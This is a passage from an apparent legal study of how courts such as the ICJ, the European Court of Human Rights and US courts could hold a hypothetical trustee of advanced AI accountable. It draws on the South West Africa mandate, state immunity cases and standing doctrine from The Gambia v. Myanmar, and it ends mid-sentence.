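States can get a binding answer from the ICJ in a dispute with an international organization by agreeing in a treaty to accept the court's advisory opinion as decisive. Advisory opinions are not binding by themselves. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities contains such a clause for disputes between the UN and a member state.

The clause mattered in the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges. In 1995 a magazine published an interview in which he suggested that some companies had too much influence over Malaysia's courts. Companies sued him there for defamation. The UN said he was immune because he had spoken as its expert, but the Malaysian courts let the cases go ahead, and a UN council asked the ICJ for an opinion. In April 1999 the Court answered that he was immune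 and that Malaysia's government should have told its courts about the UN's position. The convention required Malaysia to accept the opinion.

Another passage in the opinion is relevant to the people in State B. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted the ICJ as saying that the UN may have to bear responsibility for damage that it or its agents cause, but that claims must go through settlement procedures that the UN provides, not through national courts. The Srebrenica families could not find such a procedure.

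A treaty for an AI organization could use the same device for removal, providing that the organization loses its authority if the ICJ advises that it has seriously breached its charter. But State B could not request the opinion itself. Under the UN Charter, only the General Assembly, the Security Council, and other UN bodies and agencies that the Assembly has authorized may do so. If the treaty allowed only the AI organization to make the request, the organization would have to start the case for its own removal. The treaty would need to name another body, such as the General Assembly, and State B would have to persuade that body to act. The clause would also bind only the states and organizations that had agreed to it.

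### State bodies and state immunity

The ICJ's rules best fit a trustee that is a state body, such as an agency of State A. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any organ of a state is the state's conduct. State A could not avoid responsibility by giving the agency its own board and budget, just as a state answers for its police even if national law makes them independent of the government. State B would still need State A's consent to the case. If State B won, State A would have to carry out the judgment, even if its constitution made the agency hard to control.

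If the claimants sued the agency in another country, perhaps in State B's courts, they would face state immunity, which generally stops one country's courts from judging another country's governmental acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts, even though the crimes were grave and the victims had no other effective remedy.

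The main exception is for commercial activity. A government that buys boots or sells train tickets acts much as a company would, and many countries let their courts hear claims about such acts. China, which long insisted on absolute immunity, adopted a commercial exception in a law that took effect in 2024. The American exception covers suits based on commercial activity in the United States, on an act there connected with commercial activity abroad, or on an act abroad that is connected with such activity and has a direct effect in the United States.

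Two cases that the D.C. Circuit discussed show how narrow the commercial exception to a foreign state's immunity can be. In one, a man whom a Saudi state hospital had recruited in the United States said that Saudi authorities had jailed and tortured him after he reported safety problems. The Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because the suit was not based on the recruitment, which was commercial. In the other, a woman bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. She lost because her suit was based on the accident, and there was nothing wrongful about the sale of the pass.

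A hospital in State B that bought AI services from State A's agency would have a fairly good argument for suing under a commercial exception like this, because selling software is a commercial activity even when a state does it. Giving State A's army a special model would not count as commercial. Early release to home firms is less clear, because State A would call it industrial policy and the firms' foreign competitors would call it an unfair sales practice. American courts look at the nature of an act rather than its purpose, which would help the competitors. But a successful plaintiff would most likely receive money. An order to take the models away from the agency would interfere with how State A organizes its own government, and a commercial exception seems unlikely to allow that.

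If State A owned the AI company, the company could claim the state's immunity when sued abroad, while State A could still deny in The Hague that the company's acts were its own. American law let the state-owned Austrian railway claim Austria's immunity, but under the rules on attribution, ownership alone does not make a company's acts the state's.

### An AI system as trustee

Current law does not allow an AI system itself to be the trustee, which someone might propose because it would have no shareholders or voters to please. A trustee must be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can own property, owe duties and be a party to a lawsuit. Legislation makes companies legal persons, but AI systems do not have that status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the EU did not create one. A 2024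 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies to recognize AI as a legal person. If an AI system made all of the trustee's decisions, the claimants would have to sue the company, agency or organization that owned or operated it, and the rules for that defendant would apply. Legislation could make AI systems legal persons, but a court would still need power over whoever controlled the computers.

### Which courts can reach which trustee

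The table assumes that the trustee is based in State A and that the claimants have a legal right to bring the case.

| Trustee | ICJ | State A's courts | Courts in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No, but State B can sue State A over its own duties if State A has consented | Yes | Sometimes, mostly over business done there |
| State agency | Only through a case against State A, with its consent | Depends on State A's law about suing the government | Mostly limited to commercial acts |
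| International organization | No, but a treaty can make an advisory opinion decisive | Usually not, unless it waives immunity or an exception applies | Usually not, with the same exceptions |
| AI system | No | No, only its owner or operator | No, only its owner or operator, under the rules above |

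## How South Africa lost its mandate over South West Africa

South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, as a kind of trustee since 1920. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended that authority, but South Africa refused to leave. In 1971 the ICJ advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to withdraw. This is the closest case to what the people in State B want, though the Court did less than a judge would do in Ann's case.

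### A sacred trust

South West Africa was a German colony until South African troops occupied it in 1915. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, several of the winning powers wanted to annex the colonies they had taken. President Woodrow Wilson wanted the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to run them instead. The compromise was the mandate, under which a state would govern a territory on the League's behalf and for the good of its inhabitants. Article 22 of the League's Covenant, its founding treaty, described the well-being of these peoples as "a sacred trust of civilisation". (It also described them as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and they had little say in who would govern them.)

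South Africa accepted its mandate over South West Africa in December 1920. It could make laws for the territory and govern it much like part of its own country. In return, it had to promote the inhabitants' welfare and send the League of Nations' Council a yearly report, which a commission of experts read. From 1923 the inhabitants could also petition the League about South Africa's rule, but only through the South African government. The Allies had told Germany that states holding mandates as trustees would get no benefit from them. A similar rule stops an ordinary trustee from lending the trust's money to her own business.

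The League dissolved in April 1946. South Africa promised that month to keep administering South West Africa under the mandate, but later that year it asked the UN General Assembly for permission to absorb the territory. The Assembly refused. Every other state with a mandate either put its territory under the UN's trusteeship system or offered it independence. South Africa did neither, and in July 1949 it announced that it would send the UN no more reports.

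The Assembly then asked the ICJ what duties South Africa still had. According to the press release on the ICJ's *International Status of South West Africa* (1950), the judges found unanimously that the mandate still covered the territory. By 12 votes to 2, they also found that South Africa still had its duties, including the duty to report, and that the UN was now responsible for supervision. Judges McNair and Read dissented on supervision and reporting.

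The Court's main argument was that South Africa could not keep its authority over the territory while rejecting its duties, because both came from the mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, as South Africa claimed, its authority had lapsed too.

### The General Assembly ends the mandate

South Africa did not accept the opinion, and its negotiations with the UN, held from 1946 to 1959, produced no result. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa at the ICJ. The Court dismissed their case in July 1966, ruling that they had no legal right of their own to enforce the trust. Three months later the General Assembly ended the mandate without a court judgment.

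On October 27, 1966, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2145 by 114 votes to 2. The Assembly declared that South Africa had failed to ensure the inhabitants' well-being and had "disavowed the Mandate". It decided that the mandate was therefore over and that the UN was now directly responsible for the territory. Like the judge in Ann's case, the Assembly found a breach, ended the trustee's authority and named a successor, and it did so in one vote.

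In May 1967 the Assembly set up a council to run the territory and prepare it for independence by June 1968, but South Africa kept the council out. The Assembly had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In 1969 the Security Council told South Africa to withdraw by October 4. In January 1970, in resolution 276, it declared that South Africa's continued presence was illegal and that everything South Africa had done on the territory's behalf since the mandate ended was invalid. That July it asked the ICJ what legal consequences South Africa's presence had for states.

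### The Court's argument and Fitzmaurice's dissent

In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (June 21, 1971), the ICJ said by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. By 11 votes to 4, the judges said that UN members had to recognize its presence as illegal and avoid any dealings that implied otherwise or helped South Africa stay, and that states outside the UN should assist. They made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would only hurt the inhabitants.

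All of this depended on whether the Assembly had validly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court argued that it had, and its argument can be put in four premises.

1. The mandate was an international agreement.
2. If one side commits a fundamental breach of an agreement, the other side may end it, even if the text does not mention such a right.
3. The League's power to supervise South Africa had passed to the UN.
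4. The supervisor could decide for itself that South Africa had committed a fundamental breach, without first winning a court judgment.

It follows that the mandate ended in 1966. South Africa had no other right to govern the territory, so its presence was illegal.

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice* (1971), the British judge disputed every step of the mandate's revocation. He agreed that the mandate had survived the League and that South Africa could not annex the territory or otherwise change its status by itself, but he denied that anyone could revoke the mandate without South Africa's agreement.

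#### Whether the mandate was an agreement

The Court had called the mandate a treaty in 1962, at an earlier stage of the case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia. That allowed it to use a rule from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state end a treaty if the other side repudiates it or violates a provision essential to its purpose.

Fitzmaurice pointed out that the law of agreements also helped South Africa. Nobody can bring a new party into a contract without the existing party's consent, and South Africa had never accepted the UN in the League's place. He also asked what obligations the other party would escape by ending the mandate. When a supplier stops delivering, the customer ends the contract to stop paying, but a mandate put obligations only on the state that held it.

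This criticism seems fair, because a mandate looks more like a trust than a contract. Trust law would support the majority's result, since a serious breach is a good reason to remove a trustee, but a judge would normally make that decision.

#### Whether anyone could revoke it

Neither the Covenant nor the mandate mentioned revocation. The ICJ held that a party has the right to end an agreement for serious breach unless the agreement excludes that right. It also considered early plans for the mandates. In 1918 the South African statesman Jan Smuts had proposed that the League could transfer a mandate to another state after "flagrant and prolonged abuse". Wilson's draft of the Covenant would have let the inhabitants ask for a different state to govern them.

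Fitzmaurice thought this history proved the opposite. The negotiators had considered Wilson's proposal and left it out after the French and British representatives objected that states with mandates needed security of tenure. France's representative said that a state would have little reason to develop a territory it might lose. The League's Council also decided by unanimity, and the state that held the mandate could vote, so South Africa could have vetoed its own removal. The Council could read and criticize South Africa's reports and try to persuade it, but could not give it orders. The UN's later trusteeship agreements did not include a power of revocation either.

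The Court's president, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, answered the point about the veto in a declaration. South Africa's counsel had admitted that no state with a mandate had ever used a veto, and that the Council could have expelled South Africa from the League and then revoked the mandate without its vote. Fitzmaurice replied that if the League would have had to expel South Africa first, it clearly had no ordinary power to revoke the mandate.

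Fitzmaurice probably had the better argument about what the negotiators of 1919 intended, but on his reading a trustee could betray the trust for decades and remain trustee. The majority refused to make removal depend on "the consent of the wrongdoer". It also held that the meaning of the sacred trust had developed since 1919, and that the trust's goal was now the inhabitants' self-determination and independence.

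#### Whether the UN had become the supervisor

Here the majority relied largely on the 1950 opinion. Article 80 of the UN Charter preserved the existing rights of "any peoples" until new trusteeship agreements replaced the mandates. The Court thought the inhabitants' rights would have little protection unless someone supervised South Africa. Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss anything within the scope of the Charter, which gave it the authority to receive reports. South Africa had also said in 1945 that states with mandates should have a body to report to.

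Fitzmaurice answered that the UN was not the League's legal heir and that its founders had deliberately avoided continuity with the League. In his view, the duty to report became dormant in 1946 and would stay dormant until South Africa agreed to a new supervisor.

He also objected that, even if the Assembly had inherited the League's role, the Charter lets it do little more than discuss and recommend, apart from specific exceptions such as admitting members and approving the budget. This objection would apply to AI as well. The majority replied that the Assembly may still adopt resolutions with legal effect in particular cases within its competence. That reply is rather brief for such a large question, and it is easier to accept for a territory that the Assembly had been dealing with for 20 years than for a new subject.

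#### Whether a court had to find the breach

South Africa argued that the Assembly was not a court, so it could not find South Africa guilty of anything. The majority relied on the 1966 judgment, in which the Court had said that disagreements about how a state ran its mandate were for the League's political bodies to settle. The majority reasoned that if those bodies could not act either, nobody could respond to even the worst breach.

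Fitzmaurice thought the Assembly had acted as judge in its own cause. It had made the accusation, decided it was true and carried out the penalty, without giving South Africa the protections of a trial. It could have asked the Court for an advisory opinion about the breaches first, and he noted that it could still have done so in 1967.

The Court did not try the breaches in 1971 either. South Africa offered evidence about the purposes of apartheid, its policy of racial separation, and proposed letting the inhabitants vote on whether it or the UN should govern them. The judges refused both offers. They said South Africa's failure to report was beyond dispute. They also said the apartheid laws were on the public record, and that denying people basic rights because of their race was a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter, whatever the government's intent or the laws' effects.

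Fitzmaurice objected to both findings. He argued that the duty to report to the UN came from the 1950 opinion, which was not binding on South Africa, and that a state could not commit a fundamental breach of a duty that no binding decision had established. He also wrote that the effects of the apartheid laws were at least open to argument, and that a court should have heard that argument. Only four of the judges who had received evidence on the subject in 1965 and 1966 were still on the bench.

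His point about reporting has some force, but the one about apartheid is weaker. When a law bars people from jobs and places because of their race, a judge can find the discrimination in the text without hearing witnesses. The majority's shortcut would be much less convincing if the breach depended on how the trustee's decisions affected people or why it made them.

### A removal by a political body

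The Assembly, not the Court, removed South Africa. It had done so five years earlier and had also chosen the successor, and the Security Council had backed the removal. The Court noted that it had no general power to review the decisions of other UN bodies, and that nobody had asked it whether resolution 2145 was valid. It considered the resolution's validity only because South Africa and France had raised objections. The judges said that declaring a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it", and left further measures against South Africa to the UN's political bodies.

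So the precedent is evidence that a political body can lawfully remove an international trustee, with the Court's approval afterward, but much weaker evidence that a court could remove one itself.

South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed. Its war with the independence movement SWAPO, which had begun in 1966, lasted more than two decades. The Security Council again demanded withdrawal in 1974, called for elections under UN supervision in 1976 and approved a plan for them in 1978. In 1985 South Africa installed an interim government of its own instead. It accepted the UN plan in December 1988, in an agreement with Angola and Cuba. Namibians voted in November 1989, and the country became independent on March 21, 1990, more than 23 years after the Assembly ended the mandate.

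### Who may ask for an opinion, and when the Court declines

Only authorized UN bodies may put such a question to the Court, so neither South Africa's victims nor any single government could have done so in 1970. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question, but other authorized bodies may ask only about matters within their own work, according to an ICJ press release (2024). In 1996, the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, because the legality of weapons was not part of the organization's work. On the same day, it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

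For a case about AI, the General Assembly is a more promising route than the Security Council because no state has a veto in the Assembly. The United States or China could block a Security Council request for an advisory opinion. In 1971, South Africa argued that the Council's request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The judges disagreed, but a permanent member that is itself State A would presumably vote no. The Assembly has made requests before when the Security Council could not agree. United Nations University's *Theme*, a guide to such requests, gives the 2008 question about Kosovo's declaration of independence as an example.

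The Assembly can also act when great powers object. On May 20, 2026, it backed the Court's climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with the United States and Russia voting against, according to allAfrica (2026).

State A could still ask the Court not to answer. The Court does not need a state's consent to give an advisory opinion, but it may decline a request. A state that refuses to be sued will argue that the request is a way of suing it without its consent. Three cases show how much weight the Court gives that argument.

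In the Eastern Carelia case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia. Finland had complained that Russia broke a promise of self-government for Eastern Carelia, a region on their border. The League's Council asked the court for an opinion, but Russia was not a League member and refused to take part.

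*Separate opinion of Judge De Castro* (1971) explained why the refusal was no longer much of a precedent. The earlier court could not establish the facts without Russia, its rules at the time gave states too little protection in such cases, and the court was not formally part of the League. But the ICJ is an organ of the UN and has a duty to help the other organs. De Castro quoted the ICJ's 1950 statement that no state can prevent it from giving an opinion that the UN considers desirable.

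Morocco claimed Western Sahara, a Spanish colony, and proposed that it and Spain take the dispute to the ICJ together, but Spain did not agree. The Assembly then asked the Court for an opinion on the territory's historical ties, and in 1975 the Court answered over Spain's objections. It accepted that it should refuse to answer if doing so would get around a state's right not to have its disputes judged without its consent. But it found that the Assembly wanted the opinion for its own work on ending colonial rule, and that the opinion would not decide Spain's present rights.

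The argument for refusing to give an opinion was much stronger in the Chagos case. Britain had separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Mauritius wanted the islands back but could not sue Britain at the ICJ without its consent, so it persuaded the Assembly to ask for an opinion. The vote in 2017 was 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions. Britain said this was a dispute between two states about sovereignty, but the Court answered in 2019 because it considered the question to be about decolonization. It advised by 13 votes to 1 that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The American judge Joan Donoghue dissented because she thought the Court had gotten around Britain's refusal to consent.

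The ICJ has never refused an opinion because a state objected. State A might do better to argue that the Court lacks evidence. In Western Sahara the Court said that it needs enough information to reach a judicial conclusion. Judge Thomas Buergenthal applied that test in 2004, when the Court gave an opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank. In a passage reprinted in IJL's *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, he wrote that the Court lacked the facts for "its sweeping findings" and should have declined to give the opinion.

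State A could also complain that the procedure was unfair. In a contentious case, a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint one. South Africa asked to do so in November 1970, but the Court refused in January 1971 because it did not regard the Security Council's question as a legal dispute between states. Fitzmaurice thought the refusal was wrong because South Africa had as much to lose as any defendant.

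### What an AI trustee would lack

South Africa's critics had several things that the people in State B would not have.

| | South West Africa | AI trustee in State A |
|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | The Covenant and the mandate, which South Africa had accepted internationally | A corporate charter, a national law or a treaty, depending on the version |
| Supervisor | The League's Council, then the General Assembly | No international one, unless a treaty creates it |
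| What the trustee holds | A territory with borders | Models and data centers, which change often; models can also be copied |
| Beneficiaries | The territory's inhabitants | Every human being, including the trustee's own citizens and owners |
| Evidence of breach | Published laws and a refusal to report | Prices and release dates, with most of the reasons kept inside the trustee |
| Successor | The UN, and then the inhabitants' own government | Nobody yet |

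The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AI has no supervisor. In 1966 the Assembly could say that it had taken over the League's role as supervisor. No body has ever supervised AI on behalf of humanity, so the Assembly has no such role to inherit. It has taken up the subject, and in 2025 it created an international scientific panel on AI, but the panel writes reports and cannot end a trustee's authority.

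The mandate was also meant to end, because its purpose was to prepare the territory's people to govern themselves. The solution was therefore to give them the territory. Control of the world's most capable AI cannot go to eight billion people in the same way, so the claimants would have to propose another trustee. The Assembly's members would probably disagree about which one.

The Court's argument fails at its first premise in the company version, because a corporate charter is not an agreement between states. The argument is a little stronger in the state-body version, because State A's public promises might bind it internationally. But a promise that State A made by itself would not give anyone else the power to revoke the agency's authority.

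The international version most closely resembles the mandate, because the treaty is an agreement and a body made up of all the members could supervise the organization. Fitzmaurice's objections would still apply if the treaty did not mention removal. State A, which has the most votes, would argue that the founders had considered a power to remove the organization and left it out. South Africa made much the same argument about the mandate, and the UN took more than two decades to get South Africa out after voting 114 to 2 to end the mandate. The founders could avoid the argument by stating in the treaty who may end the organization's authority, who decides whether it has committed a serious breach, and who takes over the models.

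### A question for the General Assembly

Suppose the trustee is State A's agency, and State B persuades the UN General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. The wording of the question would matter a good deal. In 1949, as the ICJ recorded, the Assembly asked about the territory's status and South Africa's obligations, not about who was right in a dispute. More recent requests begin by listing the relevant law. The 2023 question on climate change opens with the UN Charter and several treaties, as reproduced in *UNGA Resolution* by PISFCC, a group of Pacific students who campaigned for the opinion. A question about the agency could list the relevant law and then ask about the agency's status and obligations.

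> Having regard to the Charter of the United Nations, the law that created the Agency, and State A's public undertakings to operate the Agency's AI systems for the benefit of all humanity:
>
> (a) What obligations, if any, do those undertakings create for State A under international law, and to whom does it owe them?
>
> (b) Which international body, if any, may supervise how State A performs those obligations?
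>
> (c) If State A commits a fundamental breach, may any international body end the Agency's authority over those systems, and what would the legal consequences be for State A and other states?

The draft leaves out State B, hospital prices and early releases because a question about whether State A had wronged State B would look like the lawsuit that State A had refused to accept. It also leaves out whether a breach has happened, because the judges would need the agency's internal records to decide that, and State A could withhold them. State A might call part (c) hypothetical, but the Court answered an equally abstract question in its 1996 opinion for the Assembly on nuclear weapons.

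On part (a), the Court might find that State A's promises were specific enough to bind it. On part (b), it would probably say that the Assembly may discuss the agency and make recommendations. On part (c), the answer under present law is most likely no, because no treaty gives any body that power and the 1971 argument relied on there being a mandate and a supervisor.

An opinion that State A owed a legal duty to humanity would still be useful to State B. Much like South Africa after the 1950 opinion, State A could dispute the duty but could no longer easily describe it as a private matter. The Assembly could then invite State A to accept a supervisor by treaty. The Assembly would need to change the draft for other versions of the case. If the trustee were a company, the Assembly should use part (a) to ask about State A's duty to regulate it. If the trustee were an international organization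 whose members had already voted to end its authority, the Assembly could ask only what legal consequences followed, as in 1970.

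## Who has standing to sue for all of humanity

Standing is a claimant's legal entitlement to bring a particular claim. In an ordinary trust, it is easy to tell who has it. If Ann sets up a trust for her niece, the niece can sue the trustee but Ann's neighbor cannot. When a trustee acts for all of humanity, everyone alive is a beneficiary. This might allow everyone to sue, but it could also mean that nobody can, because courts usually turn away people whose complaint is the same as everyone else's.

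### The argument that nobody can sue

The problem takes the form of a short argument.

1. A court will hear only a claimant with a special interest, meaning a stake in the case that the general public does not share.
2. A trustee for humanity owes its duties equally to every human being.
3. If a trustee breaks a duty that it owes equally to everyone, it harms everyone equally.
4. So nobody has a special interest in the breach, and no court will hear the case.

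If this is right, a trustee gets safer from lawsuits as it betrays more people, which is hard to accept. But courts have good reasons to require a special interest. Claimants with something to lose usually prepare their cases better than volunteers, and judges are reluctant to take over questions that concern the whole public.

The premise that everyone is harmed equally is often false. Suppose a hospital in State B pays $3 million a year for a diagnostic model that costs hospitals in State A $1 million. The trustee owed the same duty to a retired man in State A who never uses AI, but only the hospital lost $2 million a year. That loss gives the hospital a special interest, though perhaps only in getting its money back. A customer can usually sue over what it bought, but not necessarily over who runs the seller.

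People are more likely to be harmed equally when the complaint is about safety. If the trustee skips tests and so raises the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, the retired man and the hospital's patients face much the same danger.

Courts differ on whether a claimant needs a special interest. The International Court of Justice required one in 1966 but no longer does for some treaties.

### States at the ICJ

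The 1966 case was Ethiopia and Liberia's suit over South Africa's mandate. The Court had decided by 8 to 7 in 1962 that it could hear the case, but by 1966 one judge from that majority had died and another was ill. The judges then split 7 to 7, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote to dismiss the suit. The outcome may therefore have depended on who was on the bench.

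The Court divided South Africa's duties under the mandate into two groups. Each League member could enforce the duties that protected the other members and their citizens, such as the duty to let in their missionaries. The Court held that South Africa owed the remaining duties, which concerned the treatment of the inhabitants, only to the League as a body. Ethiopia and Liberia were suing over apartheid, which fell in the second group. They argued that the sacred trust would have no protection if no state could go to court. The majority replied that judges could not fill such a gap, and that international law did not recognize an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring in the public interest.

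Philip Jessup, the American judge, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". He argued that states had often accepted that one state can have a legal interest in how another treats people, even if it has suffered no loss itself. For example, any member of the International Labour Organization may complain that another member is breaking a labor convention both have joined.

Four years later the Court moved toward Jessup's view in a case about Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company that operated in Spain and whose shareholders were mostly Belgian. Belgium sued Spain for driving the company into bankruptcy and lost, because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. But the judges added that states owe some duties to the international community as a whole, and that every state has a legal interest in them. They called these duties obligations *erga omnes* ("toward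 all") and gave as examples the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

Many lawyers read this passage as an apology for 1966. But the court did not need it to decide the case, and elsewhere in the same judgment the court observed that the worldwide human rights treaties do not let a state take up the case of victims who are not its citizens.

The Court first applied the idea to decide who could sue in Belgium v. Senegal (2012). Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, was living in Senegal, which had neither tried him for torture nor sent him to Belgium for trial. Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time. The Court held that every party to the Convention against Torture has a common interest in its observance, so any party may ask the Court to end a breach. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, because a state owes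 them to all the other parties to a treaty. The judges also noted that if a special interest were necessary, in many cases no state could make the claim. That is the argument that nobody can sue, and the Court treated its conclusion as a reason to reject the special-interest requirement. (A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.)

#### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Two years later The Gambia, a West African country, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention.

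The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) records Myanmar's fairly complete case against letting an uninjured state sue. Myanmar said that Belgium had been specially affected in the Habré case because it had asked for Habré's extradition. It also relied on the usual rule that a state may claim only for its own citizens, and the Rohingya were not Gambian. Bangladesh was the "most natural" claimant, but it had joined the convention with a reservation to the clause that sends disputes to the ICJ. Myanmar argued that if Bangladesh could not sue, neither could any state that was less affected. Finally, it warned of a "proliferation of disputes".

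The Gambia replied that states usually commit genocide against their own citizens, or against people whose citizenship they have taken away. If only the victims' own state could sue, the Genocide Convention would therefore be useless in those cases.

In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice held that any party to the Genocide Convention may sue another without a special interest, whatever the victims' nationality. The arrival of so many refugees in Bangladesh did not affect other parties' right to sue. The Court agreed with The Gambia by 15 votes to 1, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

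The 2022 ruling left open what an uninjured state could ask for. The International Court of Justice answered that question in its November 19 judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that the Court found by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to compensate them, according to *ICJ*, a summary by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar. Myanmar has two years to report on the steps it has taken, and the Court will set the amount of compensation in a later phase of the case.

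Until then, the right of an uninjured state to demand reparation for victims had existed mostly in theory. The international lawyers Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig note in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the International Law Commission had itself described this right as partly a development of the law, and that states had hardly ever used it. Myanmar made the same point in its defense.

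The Gambia also asked the Court to order citizenship for all Rohingya, but the judges considered this "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate. Judges who would not tell a state whom to accept as citizens, even after finding genocide, would probably hesitate to remove State A as trustee and make it give up its most valuable technology because of hospital prices.

### Why AI would need a treaty

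The Gambia did not need a special interest to sue because the Genocide Convention gave it a common interest, shared with the other parties. State B has no such treaty for AI. It could still argue that the duty to run advanced AI for humanity is an obligation erga omnes. The Court added states' duties to protect the climate system to the list of such obligations in its 2025 climate opinion, but those duties rest on treaties and customary law, and AI has nothing comparable.

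Even if the International Court of Justice recognized a duty to run AI for humanity, one state could sue another there for breaching it only if the other state had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The Court applied this consent rule in *East Timor*. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had joined the Genocide Convention without excluding the clause that lets the Court hear disputes under it.

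Like the Genocide Convention, a treaty on AI would therefore have to say that each party owes its duties to all the others, and let any party take a dispute to a court. After the November judgment, the drafters would be wise to list removal as a possible remedy too. Such a treaty could help even a country that had stayed out of the court clause. If State B had made the same kind of reservation as Bangladesh, State D could still sue State A for the sake of people in State B, although State D had never bought anything from the agency.

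All of this helps only states. If State B's government is afraid to sue State A, its people would have to find another state willing to bring the case.

### Individuals in human rights courts

Individuals can sue states at some regional human rights courts. The best known, the European Court of Human Rights, hears complaints against the 46 members of the Council of Europe. A claimant must be a victim of the violation and cannot sue in the general public interest. On April 9, 2024, the court applied that rule to climate change, which affects everyone in some way and so raises much the same problem as a trustee for humanity.

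In Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland, four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The women said heat waves were especially dangerous at their age. The court held that to bring such a claim, an individual must be severely affected by climate change and have a pressing need for protection because the state has not taken reasonable measures. It called this threshold especially high, and none of the four women met it.

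The judges did allow the association to sue, because it was lawfully established in Switzerland, existed to defend people there against climate change, and could properly represent its members and others at risk. It did not have to show that any one member would have qualified as a victim. The court then held, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

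The other case, Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others, shows what would happen if people in State B sued. Six young Portuguese people sued their own country and 32 other states over emissions. The claim against Portugal failed because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. The claims against the other 32 failed because the European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which generally means people on its territory or people elsewhere whom its officials or forces control. A state's emissions do not bring the people they affect abroad under its jurisdiction. The judges feared that if they did, almost anyone in the world could bring a climate claim against a European state.

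Suppose State A and State B both belong to the Council of Europe. An association in State A that met the Swiss conditions could perhaps complain to the European Court of Human Rights that State A fails to control the trustee, but its complaint may be weak because its members get the newest models a year early and pay lower prices. The patients in State B have a real grievance, but they are outside State A's jurisdiction and so may find it harder to bring a case against it.

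In a 2017 advisory opinion requested by Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that people harmed across a border are within the jurisdiction of the state where the harm began, if that state effectively controlled the harmful activity and the activity caused the violation of their rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted a similar test in a 2021 decision on a complaint by 16 children about the emissions of five countries, but it rejected the complaint because the children had not tried the national courts first.

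This test fits some AI cases. If a system in one of State A's data centers shut down hospital computers in State B and patients died, State A might have had enough control over the data center, and the cause of the deaths might be clear. A claim about high prices would fit less well, because State B's own health budget also determines what its hospitals can afford. The Inter-American Court also cannot apply this wider test to the United States, where it would matter most at present, because the United States has never accepted the court's power to decide cases against it.

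#### Claims about the risk of extinction

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. In their view, the principle and the right to life together require states to act before anyone knows how large the danger is.

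If they are right, a claimant could rely on a legal duty, which the people in State B cannot do now. The argument helps much less with standing. A risk of extinction threatens everyone, so an individual would have great difficulty showing unusually severe exposure, which the four Swiss women could not show. An association would have a better chance, but the Strasbourg judges in 2024 could rely on decades of climate science that governments had endorsed, whereas Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists do not agree on whether AI threatens human existence. They answer that precaution is meant for this kind of uncertainty. A court might accept that, but it would be going well beyond what the Strasbourg judges did.

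A successful claim would also require the state to regulate AI better rather than remove the trustee, which could keep the models if it followed the new rules. A trustee that runs its systems safely but overcharges foreigners does not seem to violate anyone's right to life in the sense the argument relies on.

### Individuals in American courts

The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. The Supreme Court reads this to require that a claimant have an injury that is concrete, personal and either present or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), environmental groups sued over American support for projects abroad that might harm endangered animals. Two members swore that they hoped to go back to Egypt and Sri Lanka one day to see the animals. The Court held that these vague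 plans did not show an imminent injury.

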